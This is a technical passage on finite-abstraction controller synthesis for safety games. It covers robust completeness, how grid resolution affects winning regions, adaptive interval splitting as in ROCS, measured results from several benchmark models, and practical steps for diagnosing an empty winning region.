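In all three columns, the distance from 1 shrinks in proportion to η, but the general theorem overstates the loss by a factor of ten. Its proof compares states at opposite ends of a cell, while the actual loss depends only on the position of the last grid line before 1.

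The rate can be much worse in other systems. If x⁺ = 1.1x + u and the inputs are −0.1, 0 and 0.1, the true region is again [−1, 1], but a disturbance of δ removes 10δ at each end instead of 2δ. The safety guarantee becomes |x| ≤ 1 − 11η. This system drifts outwards more slowly, but its controller is also weaker, so a small error takes up a larger share of the available control.

The safety bound also implies that if the region is empty, no controller can keep the system safe against disturbances of size Lη, at least while keeping a small distance from the unsafe states. In the example, the region was empty at η = 1, which proves only that no controller withstands disturbances of 1.5. The true limit is 0.25, so this result is too loose to be useful. An empty region at η = 0.05 would have been informative, because it would have proved that no controller withstands disturbances of 0.075.

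### Regions that vanish under any disturbance

Robust completeness gives no guarantee if the winning region disappears under any disturbance, however small. The table shows two systems of this kind next to the original example. The third system has the safe set [−0.5, 0.5].

| System | True winning region | Region with a small disturbance δ | Found by refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁺ = 1.5x + u, three inputs | [−1, 1] | [−1 + 2δ, 1 − 2δ] | yes |
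| x⁺ = 1.5x | {0} | empty | never |
| x⁺ = x + x² | [−0.5, 0] | empty | only if a grid line lies exactly on 0 |

In the second system, the only input is 0. The state 0 stays where it is and every other state eventually leaves the safe set, so the winning region is the single point 0. A cell counts as winning only if all its states are winning. Every cell contains states other than 0, so no cell is winning, however fine the grid.

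The third system also has no choice of input. Its winning region is half a unit wide, so small enough cells fit inside it. Negative states move towards 0 without reaching it, and positive states move away from 0 until they leave the safe set. If 0 lies inside a cell, that cell contains positive states, so it is losing. In the cell to its left, the states nearest the right-hand edge move right into the losing cell, so this cell is losing too. The same happens in every cell down to −0.5, so the computed region is empty at every cell size that puts 0 inside a cell.

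If a grid line lies on 0 and the cells are half-open, no negative state crosses 0, and the game finds the whole region except 0. With closed cells, the game again finds none of it, because 0 belongs to the cells on both sides. Any numerical error, however small, would have the same effect.

Losing such a region often does no harm, since a real system has disturbances too, but these may act slowly. In the third system, a constant push of 0.0001 takes about 300 steps to move the state from −0.5 to 0.5, so the region could still be useful for a 100-step task.

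Some regions are also winning only under very small disturbances. *A Specification-Guided Framework for Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Li, Sun and Liu, 2021) gives a one-dimensional example in which the state has to visit one interval and later another. Without disturbance, the states from 0 to 0.012 can complete the task. With a disturbance of 0.01, none of them can. A short calculation puts the largest disturbance this region can survive at about 0.005, so a fine enough partition will capture part of it, but a designer who stops refining too early would miss it.

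### Closed regions, open regions and the view from outside

For safety, the true region is closed if the safe set is closed and bounded and the dynamics are continuous. This is because the ideal computation starts from the safe set and removes states round by round, and what remains after any number of rounds is closed. Other tasks can have open winning regions. *Robustly Complete Synthesis of Memoryless Controllers for Nonlinear Systems with Reach-and-Stay Specifications* (Li and Liu, 2018) gives an example in which a state's distance r from the origin becomes r² at each step, and the task is to reach an area around the origin and stay there. Every state with r < 1 succeeds, while a state with r = 1 stays at that distance, so the winning region is a disc without its edge. Reaching r = 0.5 takes 7 steps from r = 0.99 and 13 from r = 0.9999. An exact algorithm that works outwards from the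 target would therefore need infinitely many rounds to cover the disc.

A designer can also approximate the safe region from outside by discarding a cell only when none of its states can reach a remaining cell under any input. *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* proves, without any robustness condition, that such outer regions shrink to the true one as precision improves. If no state can stay safe, the outer region becomes empty at some finite precision, which proves that no controller exists. The outer region isn't a shield, because some of its states may be unsafe in the long run.

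States in the outer region but not the inner one are still undecided. In the original example at η = 0.05, the usual game gives an inner region of [−0.975, 0.975] and the outer game gives [−1.125, 1.125], which leaves three undecided cells at each end. For x⁺ = 1.5x, the inner region is always empty and the outer one always contains 0, so 0 remains undecided at any precision.

*An Iterative Abstraction Algorithm for Reactive Correct-by-Construction Controller Synthesis* (Mattila, Mo and Murray, 2015) builds this idea into the refinement. The algorithm solves the game on a pessimistic and an optimistic abstraction, sorts the cells into winning, losing and "maybe", and splits only the "maybe" cells. The optimistic abstraction doesn't require a monotone system. But the pessimistic one lets the input depend on the exact state, so its controller can't run as a table of inputs for each cell.

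### When a finer grid gives a smaller region

Convergence doesn't mean that every refinement helps. The winning region is certain not to shrink if two conditions hold:

- Each new cell lies inside one old cell.
- The successor set computed for part of a cell lies inside the one computed for the whole cell.

The new cells can then use the same inputs as the old ones. Their successor sets still fit inside the old winning region, so that region is winning on the new grid too.

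When cells are centred at multiples of η, halving η violates the first condition. This is also why halving η could enlarge the blocked area around an obstacle. The table shows the result for x⁺ = 1.5x + u with exact images.

| Cell size η | Edge of the winning region | Winning cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.975 | 5 |
| 0.195 | 0.8775 | 9 |
| 0.13 | 0.975 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 39 |

Halving η from 0.39 to 0.195 removes a tenth of the region, because the new grid has no line at 0.975 and the next one inwards is at 0.8775. Dividing η by three keeps the line at 0.975 and avoids the loss. The five cells of the coarsest grid cover as much as the 39 cells of the finest only because their outer edges happen to fall at 0.975. A region that shrinks between two tested cell sizes is therefore not evidence that refinement has stopped working.

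Exact images satisfy the second condition, and so do growth bounds with a fixed matrix L. Successor lists from simulation may not satisfy it, because smaller cells have new sample points that can reveal transitions the larger cells missed. If the winning region shrinks after refinement, the change may therefore correct an earlier region that was too large.

### Splitting intervals only where needed

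The tool ROCS doesn't build an abstraction in advance. It decides which boxes to split while it solves the game, as Li and Liu (2018), in *ROCS*, describe. In each round of a safety task, it takes the current candidate region Y and tests each box as follows:

1. If some input sends the whole box into Y, keep the box and record the input.
2. If every input sends the whole box outside Y, discard it.
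3. Otherwise, cut the box in half and test both halves, unless it is already narrower than the precision ε.

The boxes that pass form the next Y, and the undecided ones are dropped. Interval arithmetic bounds the images. Because the tool only halves boxes, every new box lies inside an old one.

Li and Liu prove the same kind of guarantee for this method as for a fine grid. If ρ is the Lipschitz constant and ρε < δ, the result contains every state from which a controller can win under disturbances of size δ, and only states from which it can win without them. If the inputs come from a grid with spacing μ, the condition becomes ρ(ε + μ) ≤ δ. They warn that this guarantee doesn't imply convergence to the true region, since the disturbed regions may not approach it as δ goes to zero, as with the system x⁺ = x + x².

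For x⁺ = 1.5x + u with ε = 0.1, the method ends with two boxes, [−1, 0] and [0, 1], which together are exactly the true region. The exact match is partly luck, because repeated halving of [−2, 2] puts a box edge at 1. If the safe set is [−2.2, 2.2] instead, the result is [−0.9625, 0.9625] in six boxes, compared with 19 cells for the uniform grid at η = 0.1.

Large boxes, like coarse layers, leave a learning agent fewer choices. The algorithm stops splitting as soon as one input works for the whole box, so the box [0, 1] permits only the input −0.5, although all three inputs are safe at x = 0.1. Testing smaller boxes against the final region would restore most of the lost choices.

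Li and Liu used the guarantee to measure how robust a DC-DC converter is. The current has to stay between 1.15 and 1.55 and the rescaled voltage between 1.09 and 1.17. At a precision of 0.001, ROCS found a controller in 0.36 seconds, while SCOTS had needed more than 90 seconds on a faster processor, though perhaps with different cell sizes. At precisions coarser than 0.0063, ROCS found no controller. The Lipschitz constant is 1.0737, so no controller can keep the converter within these ranges against disturbances above 0.0068 per step, and the true limit may be lower. The cutoff at 0.0063 is probably due to the halving, since 0.4/64 = 0.00625 and any coarser precision stops the tool one cut earlier.

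The savings were larger in a task with a small target, where a pendulum had to swing up and stay within 0.05 radians of upright. A uniform grid fine enough for the target has 25.6 million cells, and SCOTS had not finished building the abstraction after 12 hours. ROCS took about 400 seconds and produced 26,340 boxes.

### Random systems

With Gaussian noise in every coordinate, any state can jump out of a bounded safe set in one step. The safety game's winning region is then empty at every cell size, so a designer has to work with probabilities. Meng and Liu (2023), in *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Control Synthesis of Stochastic Systems*, prove a counterpart of Liu's theorem for this setting. Their abstraction represents a family of finite Markov models that together cover the real system. For any extra perturbation, however small, there is such an abstraction that the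 perturbed system covers in turn. The perturbation's size is bounded on average, not in every case. The proof requires Lipschitz dynamics but not the monotonicity or strong stability that earlier work relied on.

### The price of the guarantee

With exact images and a fixed list of inputs, Liu's condition becomes η ≤ (δ₂ − δ₁)/(L + 1). A domain of width D in each of n dimensions then needs

(D(L + 1)/(δ₂ − δ₁))ⁿ cells.

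If D = 4 and L = 1.5, a gap of 0.1 between δ₁ and δ₂ requires 100 cells per axis, and a gap of 0.01 requires 1,000. With three state variables, the total rises from a million cells to a billion. If the inputs are continuous, the input grid must also become finer.

Liu tested the construction on a vehicle that has to drive around obstacles to a target. Without disturbance, he used cells 0.2 wide, which gave 12,880 states and 3 million transitions, and the computation took 16 seconds. To withstand disturbances of 0.05, he used cells 0.05 wide, which gave 782,691 states and 1.7 billion transitions, and the computation took 77 minutes. There were 61 times as many states, close to the 4³ = 64 predicted by the formula, and 571 times as many transitions, partly because of the added disturbance.

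Although the computation found a controller, even this grid is too coarse for the theorem to guarantee much. The inputs in the first run were 0.3 apart. If that spacing is unchanged, the condition requires δ₂ to be at least 0.45, even with L = 1, the smallest value possible here. The vehicle moves less than 0.4 in one sampling period, so the theorem guarantees a controller only if the task is possible while the disturbance pushes the vehicle farther than it can drive in that time.

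In their 2021 paper, Li and colleagues attribute the size of such abstractions to the uniform grid, which must use one Lipschitz constant for the whole state space. Their interval method splits only where necessary and doesn't store transitions, which reduced memory use by a factor of up to 300 in some benchmarks. It performed better overall than abstraction-based methods on tasks that required high precision. But splitting doesn't remove the exponential growth. Even if only the boxes along the region's boundary reach the smallest size, their number grows roughly as (1/ε)ⁿ⁻¹, so splitting saves about as much as removing one state variable would.

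## Measured results across grid resolutions, and how to diagnose an empty winning region

Designers can rarely work out from the convergence theorems how fine a grid has to be in practice, so they need measurements. Only a few experiments vary the cell size while keeping the system, inputs and sampling period fixed. Brorholt and colleagues ran most of these, on four models, for their 2023 paper.

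### The bouncing ball at two cell sizes

The ball's successor cells were found either by simulating from n sample points along each axis of a cell or by using JuliaReach, which computes a set that is certain to contain every successor. The table shows whether the resulting winning region included the starting state.

| Cell size | Cells | Method | Time | Start in winning region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
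| 0.02 | 900,000 | simulation, n = 2 | 1 min 50 s | yes, but a test run was unsafe |
| 0.02 | 900,000 | simulation, n = 4 | 2 min 14 s | yes |
| 0.02 | 900,000 | simulation, n = 8 | 4 min 2 s | yes |
| 0.02 | 900,000 | simulation, n = 16 | 11 min 3 s | yes |
| 0.02 | 900,000 | JuliaReach | not reported | no |
| 0.01 | 3.6 million | simulation, n = 2 | 16 min 49 s | yes |
| 0.01 | 3.6 million | simulation, n = 4 | 19 min | yes |
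| 0.01 | 3.6 million | simulation, n = 8 | 27 min 21 s | yes |
| 0.01 | 3.6 million | simulation, n = 16 | 56 min 32 s | yes |
| 0.01 | 3.6 million | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | no |
| 0.01 | 3.6 million | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | yes |

JuliaReach divides each 0.1-second period into small time steps and computes a bound on the motion in each step. The last two rows differ only in the length of these steps. With 50 steps per period the tool classified the start as unsafe, and with 100 it found a shield. So the 50-step run failed because the bound was too loose, and smaller cells weren't necessary.

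The failure at 0.02 is harder to interpret. Brorholt and colleagues suggest that JuliaReach may have been too conservative there. The simulations support this, since the start stayed in the winning region even with 256 sample points per cell. But the simulations could all have missed the same rare transition, so they don't prove that an exact method would succeed at 0.02.

The 41 hours come to about 20 milliseconds for each of the 7.2 million cell-action pairs. The ball's motion is linear between bounces, which makes it relatively easy for JuliaReach, so a nonlinear system could take longer. The two methods produced similar shields, though JuliaReach's was slightly more cautious.

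At cell size 0.01, going from n = 4 to n = 16 takes 16 times as many simulations but only three times as long. A rough fit to the times suggests that about 16 of the 19 minutes at n = 4 didn't depend on the number of sample points, and much of that fixed time probably went into solving the game. At cell size 0.02, the fixed time was under two minutes. The finer grid has four times as many cells, but its fixed time was almost ten times as long, perhaps because a finer grid also needs more rounds.

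### Cruise control, the oil pump and the voltage converter

The other three models used only simulated transitions. In cruise control, a car must follow another without crashing. The oil pump must keep the volume in a tank between two limits while consumption follows a pattern that repeats every 20 seconds. Once the pump is off, it must stay off for two seconds. The DC-DC converter turns 10 volts into 15 and must keep its output within half a volt of that.

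| Model | Cell size | Cells | Points per axis | Time | Start in winning region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 1 | 190,000 | 2 | 1 min 50 s | no |
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 1.5 million | three settings | 13 to 36 min | yes |
| Oil pump | 0.2 | 280,000 | 2 | 3 min 7 s | no |
| Oil pump | 0.1 | 1.1 million | 2 | 32 min 15 s | yes |
| Oil pump | 0.1 | 1.1 million | 3 | 1 h 37 min | yes |
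| Oil pump | 0.1 | 1.1 million | 4 | 5 h 23 min | yes |
| DC-DC converter | 0.05 | 310,000 | 2 | 41 s | yes |
| DC-DC converter | 0.05 | 310,000 | 3 | 1 min 50 s | no |
| DC-DC converter | 0.05 | 310,000 | 4 | 3 min 30 s | no |
| DC-DC converter | 0.02 | 1.7 million | 2 | 3 min 43 s | yes |
| DC-DC converter | 0.02 | 1.7 million | 3 | 8 min 59 s | yes |
| DC-DC converter | 0.02 | 1.7 million | 4 | 18 min 11 s | yes |
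| DC-DC converter | 0.01 | 7.0 million | 2 | 15 min 48 s | yes |
| DC-DC converter | 0.01 | 7.0 million | 3 | 38 min 26 s | yes |
| DC-DC converter | 0.01 | 7.0 million | 4 | 1 h 19 min | yes |

The coarse grids for cruise control and the oil pump failed even with two points per axis. The system can really make every simulated move, so a tighter bound would not have helped. With the inputs and period fixed, these two models needed finer cells. Halving the cell width was enough for both, although a slightly smaller reduction might also have worked.

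Sample points were more expensive for the oil pump than for the ball. Doubling n from 2 to 4 took ten times as long.

The converter's result at 0.05 looks odd because more careful sampling made the shield disappear. The paper doesn't explain this, but the way the game works suggests a reason. With two points per axis, all the simulations start at the corners of the cell. If the corners move to two winning cells with a losing cell between them, the simulations miss the losing cell and the shield allows the action. A third point halfway along the axis may land in the losing cell, and the shield would then block the action. If enough actions are blocked this way, the starting state drops out of the winning region.

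The shield with n = 2 still passed its test runs, perhaps because the real converter rarely enters the parts of the cells where the missed moves can occur. On the finer 0.02 grid, all three values of n gave a shield, so the result there doesn't depend on the converter avoiding those parts.

### Few papers measure the winning region

All these tables report whether one starting state was winning. They don't report how much of the state space was winning, which is what a learning agent needs to know. The other experiments that vary resolution have the same gap:

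- Li and Liu computed where a Van der Pol oscillator (a standard nonlinear test system) settles to rest, at three precisions. They plotted the regions without giving their areas.
- Hsu and colleagues varied the number of layers in their DC-DC experiment and plotted run times. They stopped at four layers for the version that computes all transitions in advance and at seven for the lazy version, because coarser layers had empty winning sets. The coarsest cells were then 0.004 and 0.032 wide. The sampling period doubled along with the cell size, so these limits don't isolate the effect of the cells.
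- Mattila and colleagues tested TuLiP, a synthesis tool that splits regions until they would fall below a chosen volume. In a rectangle of area 6, it found no controller when this threshold was above 0.2 and found one when it was lower.
- The paper on UPPAAL COSHY uses one grid per model. Brorholt and colleagues remark there that a coarser grid for the ball gives a less permissive shield or an empty one, but they don't say by how much.

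None of these papers gives the volume of the winning region at several resolutions. The closest measurement comes from Peper and colleagues' hill-climbing car, where a coarser grid sharply cut the share of successful cells that the checker could verify. But that car follows a fixed policy towards a goal, so the result may not carry over to a safety game.

Li and Liu give more detail for a parking task, in which a vehicle 2 units long has to park between two others. The gap is either 2 or 0.5 units longer than the vehicle. The table gives the number of boxes in the partition.

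| Precision | Boxes, wide gap | Time | Boxes, narrow gap | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | about 181,000 | about 286 s | no controller found | not reported |
| 0.04 | 180,784 | 287 s | 1,363,551 | 564 s |
| 0.02 | 239,039 | 384 s | 2,350,808 | 1,067 s |
| 0.01 | 409,607 | 696 s | 2,430,953 | 1,223 s |

For the narrow gap, a grid resolution of 0.06 failed and 0.04 succeeded. Further refinement more than doubled the time, but according to Li and Liu it only added boxes close to the obstacles. The region therefore doesn't grow in proportion to the number of boxes.

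If a system has an approximately bisimilar abstraction, a designer can estimate how far a controller is from the most permissive one without trying several grids. *Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation* (2010) provides such an estimate. It solves the game on the abstraction with a smaller safe set, to allow for the error ε, and the resulting controller is safe for the real system.

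Measuring the region is easy on a uniform grid, since its volume is the number of winning cells times the volume of one cell. Take the braking car from earlier, with a period of 0.2 s, brakes of 5 m/s², 4 m of road before the wall and speeds up to 4 m/s. The true winning region contains every state from which the car can stop in time, so its boundary is the stopping distance v²/10. With half-open cells and exact images, the grid keeps the following shares of its area:

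| Position cells | Speed cells | Number of cells | Share of the true region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 0.5 m/s | 80 | 81% |
| 0.2 m | 0.5 m/s | 160 | 91% |
| 0.1 m | 0.5 m/s | 320 | 96% |
| 0.2 m | 0.25 m/s | 320 | 91% |
| 0.05 m | 0.5 m/s | 640 | 97% |
| 0.05 m | 0.25 m/s | 1,280 | 98% |

Starting from the second row, halving either the position cells or the speed cells doubles the number of cells. Halving the position cells recovers about half of the lost area, but halving the speed cells recovers none of it. This is because the grid rounds each movement up to a whole number of position cells, and at 0.2 m the movements for both halves of every speed cell round to the same number. A designer who halved only the speed cells could wrongly conclude that refinement doesn't help.

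### Finding the cause of an empty region

Halving every cell width takes a lot of computation, so if the winning region is empty, it makes sense to test first for causes other than a coarse grid, which take less. The same tests apply if the region isn't empty but lacks a state the designer expected to be safe.

While solving the game, the program can log the round in which each cell drops out and, for every input, one successor that had already been lost. Brorholt and colleagues say in the UPPAAL COSHY paper that an explanation of why a state is unsafe would help with debugging, and this log would provide one.

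**Compare with simulated transitions.** Keep the grid and solve the game again with successor lists from simulation. There are two main outcomes:

- The simulated region is empty too. A tighter bound can't help. The cause is the grid, the inputs, the period, the domain or the task itself.
- The simulated region is large and the sound one is empty. The gap is mostly the loss from loose bounds, as long as the simulations haven't missed much. To check this, increase n until the simulated region stops shrinking. The designer can then tighten the bound, for example with shorter internal time steps or by splitting cells only while computing their images.

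The converter at 0.05 shows why the check on n matters. A designer who tested only n = 2 would have blamed the bound and spent time tightening it, even though that grid could never work.

**Counting self-loops one variable at a time** can help diagnose an empty winning region. For each variable that the controller needs to change, the count is the number of cells in which the strongest input may leave the variable in the same interval. For the car with speed cells of 0.5 m/s, the strongest input may leave the speed in the same interval in every moving cell at a period of 0.05 s, and in none at 0.2 s.

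A high count means the period is too short for that variable's cells, and the designer should lengthen the period or narrow those cells. Narrowing the position cells would not help the car, because the adversary could still hold the car's speed constant until it hits the wall. If the count is low, something else is making the winning region empty.

Before building a larger grid, a designer can check whether the edge of the domain is causing the empty region by solving the game once with everything outside the domain counted as safe. UPPAAL COSHY has an option for this. If the region is still empty, enlarging the domain with the same cells can't help, since the test already counts every exit as safe. If a region appears, the edge was at least part of the problem, and the designer should enlarge the domain until the region is the same whether the outside counts as safe or unsafe. The shield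 from this test is only for diagnosis because it assumes that leaving the domain is safe.

**Adding inputs** starts with the actuator's limits, followed by values between them. If a winning region appears, the input list was too short for cells of this size. In the hand-solved example with cells 0.5 wide, adding the input 0 to the two extreme ones was enough to produce one.

If more inputs don't help, the task may be impossible. The designer can sometimes prove this by using the existing successor lists to solve an optimistic game, which discards a cell only when all its successors under all inputs have been discarded. The game counts a move out of the domain as survival unless leaving the domain is forbidden. If it discards the cell containing the initial state, no controller that uses these inputs can keep the system safe from that state. To rule out all controllers, the listed inputs have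 to be intervals that together cover the actuator's full range.

Proving that no controller exists can save a lot of pointless refinement. Mattila and colleagues tried a task in which the state starts in a region it can't leave and the goal lies outside that region. TuLiP spent 620 seconds dividing the region finely and found no controller, but its output could not show whether one existed. Their method proved in 25 seconds that no controller exists.

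For monotone systems, *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* derives a cell size that guarantees the gap between the two abstractions stays within a limit the designer chooses. The result applies to the braking car because more speed or acceleration never leaves it further from the wall, and the task only sets an upper limit on its position.

Some other systems become monotone when the designer reverses the signs of certain variables. The designer can check for this by drawing an arrow from each variable to every other variable it affects, marked plus for an increase and minus for a decrease. Each sign must stay the same throughout the domain, and no loop may contain an odd number of minus signs, whichever way the arrows point. The oscillator fails this test because one of its variables increases the other, which decreases the first in return.

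One way to diagnose an empty winning region is to replay the adversary's path. The replay starts from a state that ought to be safe, uses the inputs a sensible controller would use, and follows the log from that state's cell to an unsafe one. Peper and colleagues' test can then track which states of the first cell, if any, can really take the same path.

- If nothing is left after the first move, no state in the cell can make that transition, so the bound is too loose.
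- If the set becomes empty later, the moves don't fit together, and the cell where this happens is too coarse.
- If some states reach the unsafe cell, the danger is real for those inputs. The designer should try the other inputs from the same states. A state that fails under every sequence of inputs is truly losing, and no grid can save it.

For a nonlinear system, the program has to enclose these sets, and an enclosure may be so large that it stays nonempty even if the path is spurious. Simulating trajectories from many states in the first cell can show that the path is real, since it takes only one trajectory that follows the path to prove this.

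The replay can also help identify which axis to refine, as the car example shows. Suppose the car is in the first position cell, from 0 to 0.2 m, at a speed between 3.5 and 4 m/s, and the wall is at 2 m. The real car needs at most 1.6 m to stop, so it's safe anywhere in this cell. But the cell is losing on the grid, because the adversary can move the car forward by 4, 3, 2 and 1 cells while it brakes.

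In the first step, the car reaches the cell from 0.8 to 1.0 m, but no real car in this set gets as far as 0.9 m. The adversary's next move, three cells forward, is possible only from 0.9 m or beyond, so the path is spurious from the second move on. The states that reach the cell differ in position from those that allow the next move, so the position cells are the ones to split. This agrees with the table, where narrowing the speed cells brought no improvement.

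If the other tests have not explained the loss, the next step is to **shrink the cells one axis at a time**, starting with the axis that the replay points to. If there are several candidates, refining each one separately shows how much the region grows and how many cells are added. The new width should be the old width divided by a whole number, and the old grid lines should stay in place.

Refining one axis may have no effect until another is fine enough. If refining any single axis doesn't help, the designer can try refining pairs before refining the whole grid. Once a winning region appears, one further refinement is a useful check. If it adds only a thin layer at the boundary, as in the parking task, the designer can keep the coarser grid.
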